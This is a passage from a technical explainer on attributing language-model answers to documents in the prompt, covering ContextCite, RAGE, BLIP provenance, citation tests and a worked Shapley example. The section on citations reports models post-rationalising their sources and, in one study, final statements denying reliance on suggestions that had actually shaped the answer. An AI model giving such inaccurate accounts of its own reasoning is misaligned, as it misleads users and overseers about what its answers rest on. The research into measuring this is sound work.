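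### Removing documents from the prompt

When the candidate sources are in the prompt, a researcher can remove one and see the effect after a single forward pass. *ContextCite* (2024) uses this to score the sentences or documents that a model had in front of it:

1. Record the model's response R to the question with all the sources present.
2. Keep a random subset of the sources and compute the probability that the model would give exactly R with only those. This is the product of the probabilities of R's tokens, so the model doesn't have to write anything new.
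3. Repeat this for many random subsets.
4. Convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fit a linear formula with one weight for each source. A penalty on the size of the weights sets most of them to exactly zero.

The remaining weights are the scores. The method is a linear datamodel with sources in place of training examples. The penalty reflects the assumption that a response depends on only a few sources, so the method can use fewer forward passes than there are sources. Like other linear datamodels, it can fail when sources are redundant. If any one of ten sentences is enough to produce the answer, the penalty may set all ten weights to zero.

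*Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) handles redundancy by grouping similar passages and removing one group at a time. For each group, it generates several new answers without those passages and averages how much they differ from the original answer. This works if redundant passages resemble each other, but a table and a paragraph that support the same answer might end up in different groups.

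*RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that searches for the smallest set of retrieved documents that changes the answer. The tool tries single documents first, then pairs, then larger sets, starting with the most relevant sets of each size. It can remove documents from the full prompt until the answer changes, which gives the answer's resilience if the search runs to the end. It can also add documents to an empty prompt until the answer appears, which gives a smallest sufficient set.

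The two searches can give very different results. In one example, a user asks how often Novak Djokovic won a Player of the Year award between 2010 and 2019, and each document names one year's winner. The correct answer, five, depends on all five documents that name Djokovic, and the tool cites them. But removing any one of the five would presumably change the count, so the smallest set to remove has only one document.

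The order of the documents can also affect the answer. When a user asked who was the best of three tennis players, the model chose Roger Federer because of the first document, a ranking by matches won. Moving that document to second place changed the answer to Djokovic. Rorseth and colleagues present these cases as demonstrations and don't report how often such changes occur. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) describes a related method that searches for rules that hold across many subsets of the documents, such as "whenever the first document is present, the answer is Federer".

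### The smallest text that reproduces an answer

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) applies why-provenance to prompts almost directly. It defines verifiable provenance as a set of sentences from which the same model gives an equivalent answer. Such a set corresponds to a witness in a database, and it is minimal if removing any single sentence changes the answer.

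BLIP first divides the text into blocks, ranks them by relevance and finds a small number that reproduce the answer. It then removes sentences from these blocks, one at a time or in growing batches, until removing any remaining sentence would change the answer. This costs about as much as asking the original question. Starting from the full text and removing one sentence at a time took more than two hours for a document of about 9,000 tokens, and cost over 100 times as much as the original question.

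As with circuits, a search that stops when no single item can be removed may miss a much smaller sufficient set inside its result, unless the task is monotone. Lin and colleagues report that 88 to 94 per cent of tasks are monotone, depending on the model, but their figure is the average share of 100 random larger sets that kept the answer. A task that passes 90 of these tests and fails 10 isn't monotone, so the true share of monotone tasks could be much lower.

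They also claim, incorrectly, that a weaker condition is enough, namely that every sufficient set can grow to the full text one sentence at a time without losing the answer. Suppose the text has four sentences, a, b, c and d, and the answer appears only with {a}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c} and the full text. Each of these sets can grow as required. But a search that removes d first reaches {a, b, c} and stops, because removing any one of the remaining sentences loses the answer, even though a alone is enough.

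A set that is sufficient for the model may also be useless to a reader. Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5, for which {3} is a minimal provenance. In another example, the model is asked when a paper appeared and gets the right year from a reference-list entry for a different paper.

### Citations that are correct but unused

Many systems ask the model to cite its sources. A reader can check whether the cited passage supports the answer, but support doesn't show that the model relied on the passage. The model might answer from memory and then look for a document that agrees, which Jonas Wallat and colleagues called post-rationalisation in 2024.

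Lin and colleagues tested whether the sentences that a model names as its evidence are enough to reproduce its answer. The sentences were enough in 74 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 65 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 53 per cent for Gemini 2 Flash, all now old models. This tests sufficiency, so a citation could pass without having been necessary. If the model gives the same answer with no documents at all, any passage that doesn't change the answer will pass.

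*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compares models' own reports with counterfactual answers, but for suggestions placed in a prompt, not cited documents. In 59 per cent of the training examples in which a suggestion had influenced the answer, the model's final statement said that it had relied on none. In one trained version, the reasoning acknowledged 77 per cent of the influential suggestions but also 32 per cent of those that had made no difference. Training the final statement on labels from counterfactual answers made it more accurate, and a single counterfactual answer per example gave most of the gain.

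Removing a cited document only partly shows whether the model relied on it. If the answer changes, the document was necessary. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the document, or it may have used the document when it could have given the same answer from memory. The second case is another example of preemption, and deletion cannot distinguish it from the first, just as it could not identify a backup attention head. A more informative test is to alter the fact in every document that states it. If the answer changes to match, the model was relying on the documents in that run, though it might behave differently when they agree with its memory.

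### Testing all 32 subsets of five documents

Five documents have 32 subsets, so an analyst can test every one and calculate exact scores. Suppose a user asks whether a museum opens on Mondays. Documents A and B each state that it does, and C describes the café. D is a notice of Monday closures, and E states that the museum has withdrawn the notice. The model answers "yes" when

(A ∨ B) ∧ (¬D ∨ E),

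which is true for 18 of the subsets, including the full set. The 32 results supply the lineage that is otherwise missing for a language model, at least for this question and these documents.

The table also covers the case where the model learned in training that the museum opens on Mondays. It then outputs "yes" unless D is present without E, so the formula becomes ¬D ∨ E.

| Document | Responsibility | Shapley value | Responsibility, with memory | Shapley value, with memory |
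|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, opening hours | 1/2 | 5/12 | 0 | 0 |
| B, opening hours | 1/2 | 5/12 | 0 | 0 |
| C, café | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, closure notice | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/2 |
| E, withdrawal of the notice | 1 | 5/12 | 1 | 1/2 |

Without memory, the minimal supports are {A} and {B}. A tool that returns the smallest sufficient text would show the user only A or only B, so the user would not learn that a closure notice (D) existed or that the answer depended on its withdrawal. Responsibility ranks E first because removing E alone changes the answer, but it gives D the same score as the irrelevant café page. Only the Shapley value shows that D counts against the answer.

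When the model can answer from memory, the scores for A and B drop to zero, even though both documents state the answer and the model may well cite them. Testing the empty subset reveals the problem, since the model still answers "yes" with no documents. This test is worth running even when there are too many documents to try every subset. It can't show where the memory came from, because memory is exogenous here. Finding its sources means going back to the training data.

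Removing a document also moves the ones after it. If A comes first, deleting it puts B in first place, and the tennis example shows that a change of position alone can change an answer. Testing every order of every subset would take 326 forward passes instead of 32. Replacing a document with neutral text of the same length keeps the positions fixed, but the analyst must choose that text, much as an ablation requires choosing a replacement value.

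Longer answers also require deciding whether two differently worded responses are equivalent. Lin and colleagues use a language model for this, and in their tests such judges were right about 94 per cent of the time. At that rate, about two of the 32 results would be wrong. A single wrong report that the answer changed when only A was missing would raise A's responsibility from 1/2 to 1.

These scores apply to the prompt, not to the collection the search engine draws on. If A's publisher withdraws it from the collection, the search engine may replace it with a sixth document that gives the same opening hours. To find out, the analyst would have to repeat the search after each deletion, and the candidates would no longer be limited to the original five documents.
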